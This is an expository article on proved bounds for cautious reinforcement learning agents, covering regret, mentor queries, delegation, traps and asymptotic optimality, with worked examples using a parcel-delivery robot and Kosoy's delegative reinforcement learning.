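# What caution costs a learning agent: proved bounds on deference, queries and safeguards

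## What counts as a cost of caution?

A learning agent is a program that picks actions, observes what follows and adjusts its later choices. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that studies such programs, have developed several ways to make them cautious. The agent can defer, letting a trusted person pick the action, or it can ask that person questions and then act itself. A safeguard can block or replace actions that the agent cannot show to be safe. A pessimistic agent ranks its actions by how they would turn out under the worst hypotheses it still considers plausible. Each method has costs, which may include lower reward, more data, more of a person's time or more computing time. Learning theorists have proved bounds on many of these costs, using a small set of shared terms.

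### A robot with a mentor on call

An example is a robot that carries parcels between four rooms of an office building. At each step it observes its state, which is the room it is in and whether it holds a parcel, so there are eight states. It then takes one of four actions (going through one of three doors, or waiting) and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The environment consists of the doors, floors and parcels. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

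The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. From the corridor, the action "go to the office" might work only nine times in ten because the door sometimes sticks. The robot does not know these probabilities at the start, but it can phone a mentor, a person who knows the building. Papers also call the mentor an advisor, expert, demonstrator or supervisor.

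Some theorems add up the rewards over a fixed horizon of T steps. Others let the robot run forever and discount a reward t steps away by a factor of γ^t, for some γ below 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, a reward 69 steps away counts for half, and no policy can be worth more than 100 if each reward is at most 1. Theorems also differ in their units. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) multiplies everything by 1 − γ so that values lie between 0 and 1, which turns a loss of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) into one of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). For an effective horizon of a million steps, the same loss is about 31,600 before this rescaling and 0.032 after it.

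### Four currencies

Regret is the reward a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it as the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best informed policy. If the best policy earns 0.9 per step and the agent averages 0.85 over its first 1,000 steps, its regret is 50.

Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs before it can, with high probability, produce a policy within a stated distance of the best. A regret bound often yields a bound on sample complexity. Suppose the robot works for K episodes, each a run of H steps after which it returns to its start, and we then pick at random one of the K policies it used. The expected shortfall of that policy is the total regret divided by K. With S states, A actions and regret of order √(SAH³K), Chen and colleagues show that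 about SAH³/ε² episodes reduce the shortfall to ε. For the parcel robot with H = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a shortfall of 1 (out of at most 20) takes 256,000 episodes, and halving that shortfall takes four times as many. The conversion does not work in reverse, since a robot that trains in a simulator may need millions of samples without losing any real parcels.

A query is a request by the agent to see what the mentor would do, or to see a label or reward it could not otherwise observe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent sees the mentor's action and then acts itself. Kosoy studies deferral, where the mentor's choice changes the environment directly. Either way the cost is human attention, which must be counted separately from regret because a robot that asks at every step has no regret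 against its mentor but saves the mentor no work. Plaut and colleagues therefore treat regret and queries as two objectives. They note that the two could be merged into a single score, but that it is unclear how to weight one against the other.

Computation is the easiest of the four to overlook, since a theorem about regret can hold for an algorithm that is too slow to run. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives an algorithm that keeps a weight on every policy in a finite list. The list is chosen so that at least one policy in it is close to the mentor's. If each state is described by one number, the class of possible mentor policies has VC dimension 2 (a standard measure of how rich a class is), and the number of time steps T is a million, the paper's bound allows a list of about 170 billion policies. The running time is at least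 the length of the list times T. The paper leaves open whether a faster method exists.

### What the growth rates mean

Theorists usually report how a cost grows with T and drop the constants. The table gives four growth rates in round figures.

| Regret of order | Total over 1,000,000 steps | Average per step | Total over 100,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100,000,000 |
| T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 0.032 | 1,000,000 |
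| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| T^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 0.002 |

If regret is of order T, the robot loses as much per step in its last year as in its first. Regret of order T^(3/4) or √T is sublinear, so the average loss per step goes to zero, much faster for √T. Regret of order T^(−1/3) is subconstant, so the total loss goes to zero as the horizon T grows.

The last row compares runs of different lengths. Losses never shrink during a run, but a longer run can have a smaller total because the designer gives a robot that will work for longer a stricter threshold, from the first step, for treating a situation as unfamiliar and asking. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want this kind of guarantee because a reward in their model is the chance of getting through a step without catastrophe, so a low average loss is not enough. If each unit of regret were a wrecked robot, √T would mean a thousand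 wrecks in a million steps. A total of 0.01 means one extra chance in a hundred of catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor.

The 2024 and 2025 papers also show why regret and queries need to be counted separately. For one-dimensional states, the 2024 algorithm has catastrophe regret of order T^(−1/3) and makes on the order of T^(5/6) queries. For the 2025 algorithm, the orders are T^(−1/4) and T^(3/4). At a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 algorithm has regret of 0.01 and makes 100,000 queries, while the 2025 algorithm has regret of 0.03 and makes 31,600. Which is better depends on how much the mentor's time is worth.

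At realistic horizons, constants can outweigh differences in growth rate. If the robot only has to choose among four delivery routes with noisy payoffs, it faces what theorists call a bandit problem. A standard method, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), always takes the route whose plausible best payoff is highest. Chen and colleagues prove that its expected regret is at most 8√(AT log(T²/δ)), where δ is a confidence setting. With four routes, a million steps and δ = 0.1, that bound is about 87,500, well above the 31,600 in the table for a growth rate that is worse in the long run. Comparing bounds at a particular T therefore requires including the constants.

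### Regret against whom, and in which building?

Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 per step and the mentor earns 0.8. After a million steps, a robot that copies the mentor perfectly has zero regret against the mentor and 100,000 against the best policy, and the latter grows in proportion to the number of steps. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, who may be suboptimal. They start the agent and mentor from the same state, so the agent's regret includes losses from the states its own choices lead to. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, which is more demanding and requires assuming that the mentor never enters a trap (a state from which no later behaviour can recover the lost long-run value) and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. Under this measure, an agent that always defers can still have high regret. For example, when all actions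 are safe, a mentor who acts at random meets both conditions, but a robot that always defers to that mentor loses a fixed share of the reward forever.

Regret also depends on the environment. The hypothesis class is the set of environments, or of mentor policies, that the agent considers. Worst-case regret is the agent's highest regret over all members of the class, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the minimax policy as the policy that minimizes it. Bayesian regret is the average over the class, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior, the probability the agent gives it before seeing any data.

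A worst-case regret bound also bounds the average regret under every prior, because a maximum is never below an average. A bound on average regret gives a weaker guarantee for the worst case. If N hypotheses have equal weight and the average regret is r, a single hypothesis might account for all of the regret, so the bound for any given hypothesis is N times r. Kosoy makes this conversion and accepts the factor N. With 50 equally weighted floor plans and an average loss of 1 percent of the reward, the guarantee for the actual floor plan is a loss of at most 50 percent. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the most damaging prior can put all its weight on one environment, so minimax regret is the same whether an adversary picks a prior or an MDP.

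Many guarantees hold only for an algorithm that knows T, or γ, in advance. An anytime algorithm does not need to. Kosoy states that the delegative algorithm is not anytime, since its parameters depend on the discount factor. For sublinear regret in standard online learning, the doubling trick removes the need to know T by running the algorithm with horizon 1, then restarting it with horizon 2, then 4, and so on. If each block of length L has regret of order L^(3/4), the total is at most about 2.5 times the regret of a single well-tuned run.

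Plaut and colleagues write that doubling also removes the need to know the horizon T from their catastrophe-avoiding algorithm. That does not seem to follow for subconstant regret. If regret scales as T^(−1/3), successive blocks have regret 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on, which adds up to nearly 5 instead of tending to zero. Against an optimal mentor, total regret cannot fall as steps accumulate, so the total for any algorithm that is fixed for all horizons can tend to zero only if it is zero throughout. Needing to know the horizon is therefore one of the costs of the subconstant guarantee.

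### Unavoidable, artifact or undecided

An upper bound is a guarantee that one particular algorithm's cost is at most a stated amount. The UCB formula is an example. A lower bound is a proof that, under the stated assumptions, every algorithm incurs at least a stated cost on some problem.

It may seem odd that anyone can prove something about every algorithm, including those nobody has invented. The usual method is to build a family of environments so alike that no learner could tell them apart in time. Chen and colleagues use a machine with two states, working (reward 1) and broken until the episode ends (reward 0). Each of A actions breaks it with probability about 1/H, except that at every step of the episode one action is slightly safer, by an amount g. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

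- Detecting a gap g in an event of probability 1/H takes about 1/(Hg²) trials per action, so about A/(Hg²) episodes in all.
- Before that point any learner picks a wrong action at least a third of the time, averaged over the possible positions of the safer one.
- A wrong pick costs about g times the remaining rewards, of which there are up to H, and an episode has H picks. That makes a loss of order gH² per episode.
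- Choose g so that K episodes are just too few, which means g of order √(A/(HK)). The total loss is then of order √(AH³K).

Placing S/2 such machines side by side gives √(SAH³K). Averaging in the second step is valid because the worst case is at least as bad as the average.

A lower bound applies to at least one problem in a class, but others may be much easier. For example, if the three inferior delivery routes are each worse by 0.5 per step, a second bound for UCB caps its regret at about 1,800, compared with 87,500 from the worst-case formula. A lower bound also holds only under its assumptions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any algorithm whose queries grow more slowly than T has worst-case regret tending to 1, which means near-certain catastrophe even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their own algorithm's regret of order T^(−1/3) does not contradict this, because it relies on the further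 assumption that the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class.

By these definitions, a reported cost is unavoidable under given assumptions if a lower bound matches it. It is an artifact if, under the same assumptions, another algorithm avoids it or a better proof shows that the original algorithm doesn't incur it. It is undecided if a gap remains between the best upper and lower bounds.

Chen and colleagues give examples of each. The √(SAH³K) regret is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors, and a known algorithm achieves it. The logarithm in the UCB bound is an artifact that refined methods remove. Artifacts can be large. For estimating the value of a policy from simulated samples, a first proof requires data in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^4, while a sharper proof for the same algorithm requires only 1/(1 − γ)^3. At γ = 0.99, the first proof overstates the data needed by a factor of 100.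 Sometimes the extra data is really needed, but only by one method. Q-learning, which learns the values of actions without modelling the environment, needs data in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^4, while a variant with less noisy updates reaches the optimal rate when the target error is at most 1. Chen and colleagues describe learning on the job in discounted MDPs as not fully solved.

An unavoidable cost need not be a cost of caution. UCB is a bold learner that tries every action, yet its regret is of order √(AT), and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. That regret comes from not knowing in advance which actions are best, so only a cautious agent's regret beyond it counts as a cost of caution. Subtracting this baseline works only where a bold learner can recover from its mistakes.

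## Why can no agent learn safely alone when some mistakes are permanent?

Suppose the parcel robot starts in front of two identical doors. One opens onto the mail room, where the robot will earn 1 per step forever. The other opens onto a stairwell. If the robot falls down the stairs, nobody comes to fetch it and it earns 0 per step forever. In a second building the doors are swapped, and the robot does not know which building it is in. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Kosoy uses a similar problem, in which one action earns 1 for as long as the agent keeps choosing it and the other leads to a trap.

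### Every algorithm loses half the reward somewhere

Let p be the probability that the robot tries the left door first. Nothing it has seen distinguishes the two buildings, so p is the same in both. A wrong choice loses T − 1 in reward, since only the first step gives the same reward either way. The expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1) if the mail room is on the left and p(T − 1) if it is on the right. These add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more. Over a million steps that is about 500,000, for any algorithm with any amount of computing power. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of exactly (T − 1)/2 in both buildings, so the upper and lower bounds match. With four doors of which only one is safe, the same argument gives a bound of about three quarters of T.

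A bandit learner has regret of order √T because its evidence is noisy and accumulates slowly. Here the robot can tell which building it is in from a single reward, but it may already have fallen down the stairs by then.

The robot still loses reward if it refuses to choose. Suppose it can also wait in the corridor for a reward of 0.8 per step. It loses 0.2 per step while it waits and, averaged over the two buildings, 0.5 per step once it has picked a door. Its average regret over T steps is therefore at least about 0.2T, or 200,000 over a million steps. It achieves this minimum by waiting forever, which keeps it safe, but it never learns anything.

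Now suppose the robot can call a mentor once. A mentor who knows the building names the safe door, the robot takes it, and its regret is 0 in both buildings. The lower bound no longer applies because the mentor's answer differs between the buildings, so p can too. But if the mentor mistakenly names the stairwell with probability q, a robot that obeys has regret of about qT against the best policy. If q is one in a thousand, regret is about 1,000 over a million steps, and it still grows linearly with T.

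### Asymptotic optimality and the need to try everything

Sublinear regret may be too strict a goal, because it compares the agent with what was possible at the start, before any mistakes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a more forgiving goal, which compares the agent only with the best it can still do from where it is. The agent's value at a given step is its expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best value still available goes to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the average of that gap over time goes to zero.

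As Lattimore and Hutter point out, a robot at the bottom of the stairwell passes this test, because nothing it could do there would earn more. The test is so lenient that one might expect a cautious agent to pass it easily.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved otherwise in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, with no resets. They assume the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches 1.

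The proof starts with a single action, pulling a lever in the basement. Suppose the robot passes the lever again and again but pulls it only twelve times in all. A second building could be identical except that the thirteenth pull brings a reward of 1 at every step forever. A program can describe that building, so it belongs to the class. The robot never makes the thirteenth pull, so its experience is the same in both buildings. But in the second building, the best available value is 1 every time the robot passes the lever, while the robot's own value stays below 1 by some fixed margin. The robot is therefore not asymptotically optimal.

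An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore pull the lever infinitely often. By induction, the same holds for sequences of actions. If the robot carries out the first four steps of a five-step sequence infinitely often, it must also follow them with the fifth infinitely often. In the strong case, if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent follows every computable policy from it, for every finite number of steps, infinitely often.

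Suppose one of those sequences destroys the robot with probability at least ε. Each separate trial multiplies its chance of survival by at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the chance of survival is at most 0.7 percent after 500 trials, and it falls to zero over infinitely many. The robot can survive only if it eventually stops getting opportunities to try such a sequence. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of capacity before it could no longer destroy itself. A chess program never had that ability, so it has lost no capacity. They prove that, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is either destroyed or incapacitated. For weak optimality, they prove the same about opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

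Such agents exist in theory. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a randomised policy that achieves this, provided the agent's horizon does not keep growing. Randomising helps because it lets an agent explore less and less often without ever stopping for good, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

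That schedule also suggests how long destruction might take, which the 2020 theorem leaves open. If every exploratory step from the second onwards were fatal, the robot's chance of surviving to step T would be 1/T. If only one in ten were fatal, its chance of surviving a million steps would be about a quarter. A robot that explored with probability 1/t² would have an even chance of surviving forever, even if every exploratory step from the second onwards were fatal. But it would explore only finitely often, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

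Whether the theorem applies depends on what the agent can rule out before it starts. The proof needs a building in which a lever that has failed twelve times works on the thirteenth pull. An agent whose hypothesis class excludes such buildings has no reason to keep pulling, and the theorem does not cover it. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

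### A Bayesian agent may stop exploring too soon

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected discounted reward under its prior, updated on what it has seen, so it also explores only when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical, incomputable agent that gives some prior weight to every computable environment. Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, first proved that AIXI can be suboptimal. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, states the general theorem that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal if the class of environments considered contains all computable ones.

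Cohen and colleagues work through a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that it gives 0 forever. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying action 1 once and keeping it if it gives 1 is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. But suppose it tries action 1 again at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that action 1 will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the safe 0.5 forever. If action 1 starts giving 1 at step 101, the agent never finds out and loses half the available reward from then on.

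Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad prior can keep an agent from ever exploring. For any computable policy, such as waiting in the corridor, and any small number ε, they build a prior that puts weight 1/2 on an environment that looks ordinary while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. An ordinary mixture of all environments gets weight ε/2. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so no observation can shift the balance between them. Deviating is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent follows the policy for as long as doing so is worth more than ε. With ε = 0.01, a robot that earns a reward of 0.02 per step in the corridor will stay there even if delivering parcels would earn 0.9. Its regret over a million steps is 880,000.

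Leike and Hutter built this prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, to make a point. They regard the universal Turing machines behind it as unnatural, but concede that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also note that, as an exception, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in MDPs where the agent can always get back to every state and the horizon grows without limit. The severity of under-exploration therefore depends on the prior, but no choice of prior removes it entirely in the class of all computable environments.

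The usual fix is to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. But this makes the agent asymptotically optimal in the weak sense, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to it. Leike and Hutter similarly object that BayesExp, another exploring agent, has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

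A Bayesian robot's choice at the two doors depends on its prior. If it considers both buildings equally likely and receives a reward of 0.8 per step in the corridor, it waits there forever. If it is 90 percent sure that the left door is safe, it goes through, and it falls if it is in the building where that door is unsafe. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, conclude that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some form of outside guidance.

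### What the escape routes assume

Most published regret bounds rely on an added assumption that avoids the two-door problem. The table shows the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve under such an assumption if it cannot wait in the corridor.

| Added to the two-door problem | Expected regret over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 500,000 |
| A hint that is right 99 times in 100 | 10,000 |
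| A way back that takes 1,000 steps | 500 |
| A return to the doors every 20 steps | 10 |
| One call to a mentor who is always right | 0 |

Episodic learning works because of resets. The robot falls at most once, loses the rest of that episode and knows the right door from then on. This assumes that someone carries the robot back upstairs and that nothing it broke stays broken. That is true in a simulator, but Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as counterexamples, where a simulation may miss details that matter. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a paper on learning without resets, describes how even small risks compound. If each step carries a chance of 0.001 of entering an irreversible state, 37 percent of robots are still working after 1,000 steps and 0.005 percent after 10,000.

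Other theorems assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. No mistake is then permanent, but recovering from one takes time. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret of order √(DSAT) for such MDPs, where the diameter D is roughly the number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. For the parcel robot's eight states and four actions, ignoring constants, the bound is about 18,000 over a million steps if D is 10. If D is about 31,000, the bound reaches a million, the maximum total reward. A trap is the limiting case, in which the way back is infinitely long. Leike and colleagues also prove sublinear regret for Thompson sampling in a much broader class of environments than MDPs, but only by assuming recoverability, which they call an unavoidable assumption.

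Another approach leaves the environment unchanged and changes how regret is measured. If regret at each point compares the agent with the best it could do given its past mistakes, a robot in the stairwell incurs no further regret. Asymptotic optimality and some definitions of regret work this way, but they leave out the harm already done. Plaut and colleagues object that a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can even achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into traps, where the optimal policy may be very simple.

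Prior knowledge can address the harm, but it has to be very reliable. If a hint is wrong with probability q, regret over T steps is about qT, so limiting the expected loss to one step's reward over a million steps requires a hint that is wrong at most once in a million. In some papers the agent starts with the exact list of forbidden actions, and in others with a policy already known to be safe. Either way, someone else has already found out what is dangerous. Kosoy argues that people already have this knowledge for any task a person can do, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to specify. This is a reason to let the agent ask instead, as in Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning.

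Asking assumes that a mentor can be reached before the irreversible step and does not walk into traps. The mentor need not recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to tell that it is dangerous. A mentor who only has to act can therefore know less than an overseer who has to veto the agent's bad ideas. Asking also assumes that the agent does not have to call too often. One call was enough at the two doors because there was only one thing to learn. If the robot met a new, unrelated pair of doors every day, it would have to call every day.

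## What does delegation cost with a finite set of hypotheses?

A robot that can call a mentor avoids the linear regret of the two-door problem, provided it knows when to call. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a rule for when to call. Kosoy proves that, under this rule, the average loss per step compared with the best policy goes to zero as the horizon grows, even in buildings with traps such as stairwells. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for agents that avoid traps through prior knowledge or human help.

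### How the agent decides when to delegate

The robot has its ordinary actions and one extra action, delegation. When it delegates, the mentor picks an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the robot had picked it. The robot then sees the mentor's action and the new state. It knows the reward for each state but not which of N hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis specifies transition probabilities (how the building works) and a mentor policy (how the mentor would behave in that building).

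The theorem assumes that the mentor is "ε-sane" under every hypothesis, meaning that it never enters a trap and, in every state, has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal for long horizons. With ε = 0.1, a mentor who takes a suboptimal action 89 percent of the time in each state still qualifies, as long as those actions do no permanent harm.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The robot starts by giving each hypothesis probability 1/N, and it divides time into intervals of L steps.
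2. At the start of each interval it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis until the interval ends. This is posterior sampling, another name for Thompson sampling.
3. Before each action it runs a safety check. If the mentor would sometimes take this action in this state under every hypothesis still on the list, the robot acts. If the mentor would never take it under even one of them, the robot delegates.
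4. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's action.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If that includes the one it is following, it spends the rest of the interval on any action that passes the safety check, and delegates when none does.

The check doesn't require a description of traps. If the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes is one the real mentor sometimes takes, and a sane mentor never takes a fatal action.

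Discarding hypotheses allows the robot to take calculated risks. If it never discarded any, a floor plan with a probability of one in a billion could keep it calling. But the robot may discard the true hypothesis, and then the check no longer protects it. Kosoy's upper bound on the chance of this is η(N − 1), which is 9 percent for ten hypotheses and η = 0.01.

### Four sources of loss

Theorem 1 in Kosoy's paper bounds the average normalised regret over the N hypotheses, weighted equally. Normalised regret lies between 0 and 1, and its average is at most a constant C times the sum of four terms. In the table, A is the number of actions, and τ measures how fast the value of a state can change as γ changes, averaged over the hypotheses. Roughly, τ is how many steps' worth of reward the agent can lose through a recoverable error.

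| Source of loss | Term |
|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | ηN |
| Changing plans between intervals | τ/L |
| Following a wrong hypothesis | √((1 − γ)L ln N / η) |
| Delegating | (1 − γ)L ln N (1/ε + A) / η² |

Changing plans can lose value because an interval may end with the robot in a bad position to start the next plan. Each time this happens, it lowers normalised value by about (1 − γ)τ, and an effective horizon contains 1/((1 − γ)L) intervals.

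The bounds for wrong hypotheses and for delegation both come from a limit on how much the robot can learn. With N hypotheses, the robot starts with uncertainty ln N, which is 2.3 for ten hypotheses, and it cannot remove more than that. If following a wrong hypothesis earns less than following the true one would, the two must predict different rewards, so the rewards the robot receives are evidence about which is true. The robot therefore cannot keep losing reward this way without learning which hypothesis is true.

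Delegating also gives the robot information. The robot typically delegates because the mentor would take the planned action with probability above ε under one surviving hypothesis and never under another. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so watching the mentor reduces the robot's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. For ε = 0.1, Kosoy's formula gives a reduction of at least 0.038η per delegation. Dividing ln N by this amount gives an upper bound on the expected number of delegations over the whole infinite run. In the proof, each delegation can lose up to one interval's reward, or (1 − γ)L.

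The second factor of 1/η in the delegation term comes from a technical step in the proof, which compares the real run with one in which the robot draws the true hypothesis. The robot draws it with probability at least η, so delegations are at most 1/η times as likely in the comparison run as in the real one.

A smaller η protects the true hypothesis but leads to more delegation. Longer intervals mean fewer changes of plan but increase the loss from a bad interval. If η = (1 − γ)^x and L = (1 − γ)^(−y), the four terms scale as powers of 1 − γ with exponents x, y, (1 − x − y)/2 and 1 − 2x − y. The smallest exponent determines the bound, so the best compromise makes it as large as possible. If the smallest exponent is e, then x and y are at least e, so e ≤ 1 − 2x − y ≤ 1 − 3e, which gives e ≤ 1/4. Setting x = y = 1/4 makes all four exponents equal to 1/4.

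Normalised regret is therefore of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations grows like 1/η, or (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Corollary 1 turns the average into a guarantee for each hypothesis by multiplying by N:

normalised regret < C · [N^6 ln N (1/ε + A)(τ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

### Ten floor plans and a very long horizon

Suppose the parcel robot has ten hypotheses and four actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 9. The quantity in square brackets is about 3.2 × 10^8, and its fourth root is 134. Normalised regret cannot exceed 1, so with C = 1 the guarantee adds no information until the effective horizon reaches about 3.2 × 10^8 steps, or about ten years at one step per second.

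| Effective horizon | Average regret, bound | Worst-case regret, bound | Threshold η | Expected delegations, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.42 | 4.2 (empty) | 0.042 | 1,400 |
| 320,000,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 6,100 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.13 | 0.0013 | 45,000 |

The last column does not depend on C, because Kosoy's information argument has explicit constants. It is an average over the hypotheses, for an idealised robot that learns which hypothesis is true whenever it is about to discard the true one. At the ten-year horizon, the robot calls the mentor on about one step in 53,000. The demand on the mentor's time is a smaller problem than how long the robot must run before the regret guarantee becomes meaningful.

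Kosoy does not compute C, and doubling it multiplies the required horizon by 16. The corollary also absorbs the sum of the four terms into its constant. If we set C = 1 in Theorem 1 instead, the terms add up to about three times the leading one, and the worst-case guarantee starts at 2.6 × 10^10 steps, or about 800 years.

The number of hypotheses matters even more. With 100 hypotheses and everything else unchanged, the corollary needs 6.4 × 10^14 steps, or about 20 million years at one step per second. In *Entropic Regret I*, a forum essay, Kosoy calls this power-law growth in the number of hypotheses a weakness of the bound and proposes a finer measure, the entropy of the prior. The essay's theorems cover only environments without traps.

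### Which part comes from the proof?

Most of the ten years comes from converting the average-case bound to a worst-case bound. The average-case bound drops below 1 after about 32,000 steps, or nine hours. The conversion multiplies the regret bound by N = 10, which multiplies the required horizon by N^4 = 10,000.

That factor is probably an artifact. For a finite list of hypotheses, a standard minimax argument shows that the lowest worst-case regret of any randomised policy equals the lowest average regret achievable under the hardest prior. Kosoy states Theorem 1 only for equal weights, but the main steps seem to work for any prior, since the initial uncertainty is never more than ln N and the chance of discarding the truth is still at most about ηN. If so, some policy achieves roughly the average rate in every building, with τ replaced by its largest value. That policy need not be Kosoy's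 algorithm, and finding the hardest prior could take a lot of computation.

The exponent 1/4 is harder to judge, because Kosoy proves no matching lower bound. The best possible exponent over all problems that the theorem covers is between 1/4 and 1/2. To see why it cannot exceed 1/2, suppose every action is safe and the mentor picks actions uniformly at random under every hypothesis. The mentor is sane if ε is below 1/A, but watching the mentor teaches the robot nothing about which action is best. The robot then faces an ordinary bandit problem, in which normalised regret of order √(1 − γ) is unavoidable.

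Some delegation is also unavoidable. If a mentor at the two doors waits 89 percent of the time and otherwise walks through the safe one, the robot learns nothing until the mentor moves. A robot that refuses to gamble therefore needs about nine delegations on average. This example supports the factor 1/ε in the bound but not the growth with the horizon, because the robot needs about nine delegations however long it runs afterwards.

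When there are few states, a simpler rule seems to avoid that growth. A sane mentor never takes a fatal action, so any action the robot has seen the mentor take in a state is safe there. The robot could delegate a fixed number of times in each state and afterwards use only the actions it has seen the mentor take there. With ε = 0.1, 186 delegations in a state reduce the chance of missing the optimal action there to one in 3.2 × 10^8. For eight states the total is about 1,500 delegations, and it grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. If safe actions connect all the rooms, an ordinary learner restricted to the observed actions should have regret of order √(1 − γ), up to logarithms.

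However, the number of delegations under the simpler rule is proportional to the number of states. A building with a million states would need 186 million delegations, while Kosoy's bound of 6,100 does not depend on the number of states. Kosoy leaves bounds in terms of states and actions to future work. The exponent 1/4 therefore looks like an artifact for small state spaces, but whether it is one for large state spaces is undecided. With infinitely many states, the robot may never see the same state twice, and the simpler rule fails.

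Kosoy's later forum work has not improved the exponent for delegation. *Improved regret bound for DRL* uses a sharper inequality to remove the factor 1/η from the loss due to wrong hypotheses, but the delegation term still limits the exponent to 1/4. With constants set to 1, the note's prefactor in the ten-hypothesis example is 17.4, compared with 13.4 for the average bound in the 2019 paper, so the note does not improve on the published result in this case. Removing one of the two factors of 1/η from the delegation term as well would raise the exponent to 1/3, but would take a new argument.

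In *Dimensional regret without resets*, Kosoy obtains a regret bound of order √(1 − γ), up to a logarithmic factor, for environments where the agent can never lose long-run value. Kosoy names delegation as the goal but does not reach it, and warns that such a strong no-traps condition would translate into a stronger condition on the mentor.

### What a better mentor buys

Kosoy first set out the approach in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's task is harder there, since it cannot see its rewards and the environment need not be an MDP, but it has a much better mentor, who knows both the environment and the rewards. The mentor is a "soft maximiser", who takes better actions with exponentially higher probability. A parameter β sets how strongly the mentor favours better actions, and it has to grow faster than t^(2/3) for an effective horizon of t steps.

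Kosoy illustrates this with three actions: a trap, one that gives a reward of 0 and one that gives a reward of 1. At t = 1,000,000, a mentor with β near t^(2/3) = 10,000 takes the trap with a probability of about e^(−10,000), but prefers the reward of 1 to the reward of 0 by only about 1 percent, because a single step's reward is a millionth of what is at stake. An agent that always delegates would therefore be very safe but earn only about half the available reward. Kosoy's agent does not know at first which action is which. It delegates on the order of 10,000 times, which is roughly the number of observations needed to detect a 1 percent preference, and then repeats the action the mentor took most often.

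A commenter on the essay explained where the exponent 2/3 comes from. The agent acts alone when the expected loss is below t^(−1/x)/β, where the designer chooses x. Over t steps, these losses add up to about t^(1 − 1/x)/β. The agent also delegates at most about t^(2/x) times and loses about 1/β each time, because the mentor is imperfect. The two totals have the same order at x = 3, where each is about t^(2/3)/β. They go to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

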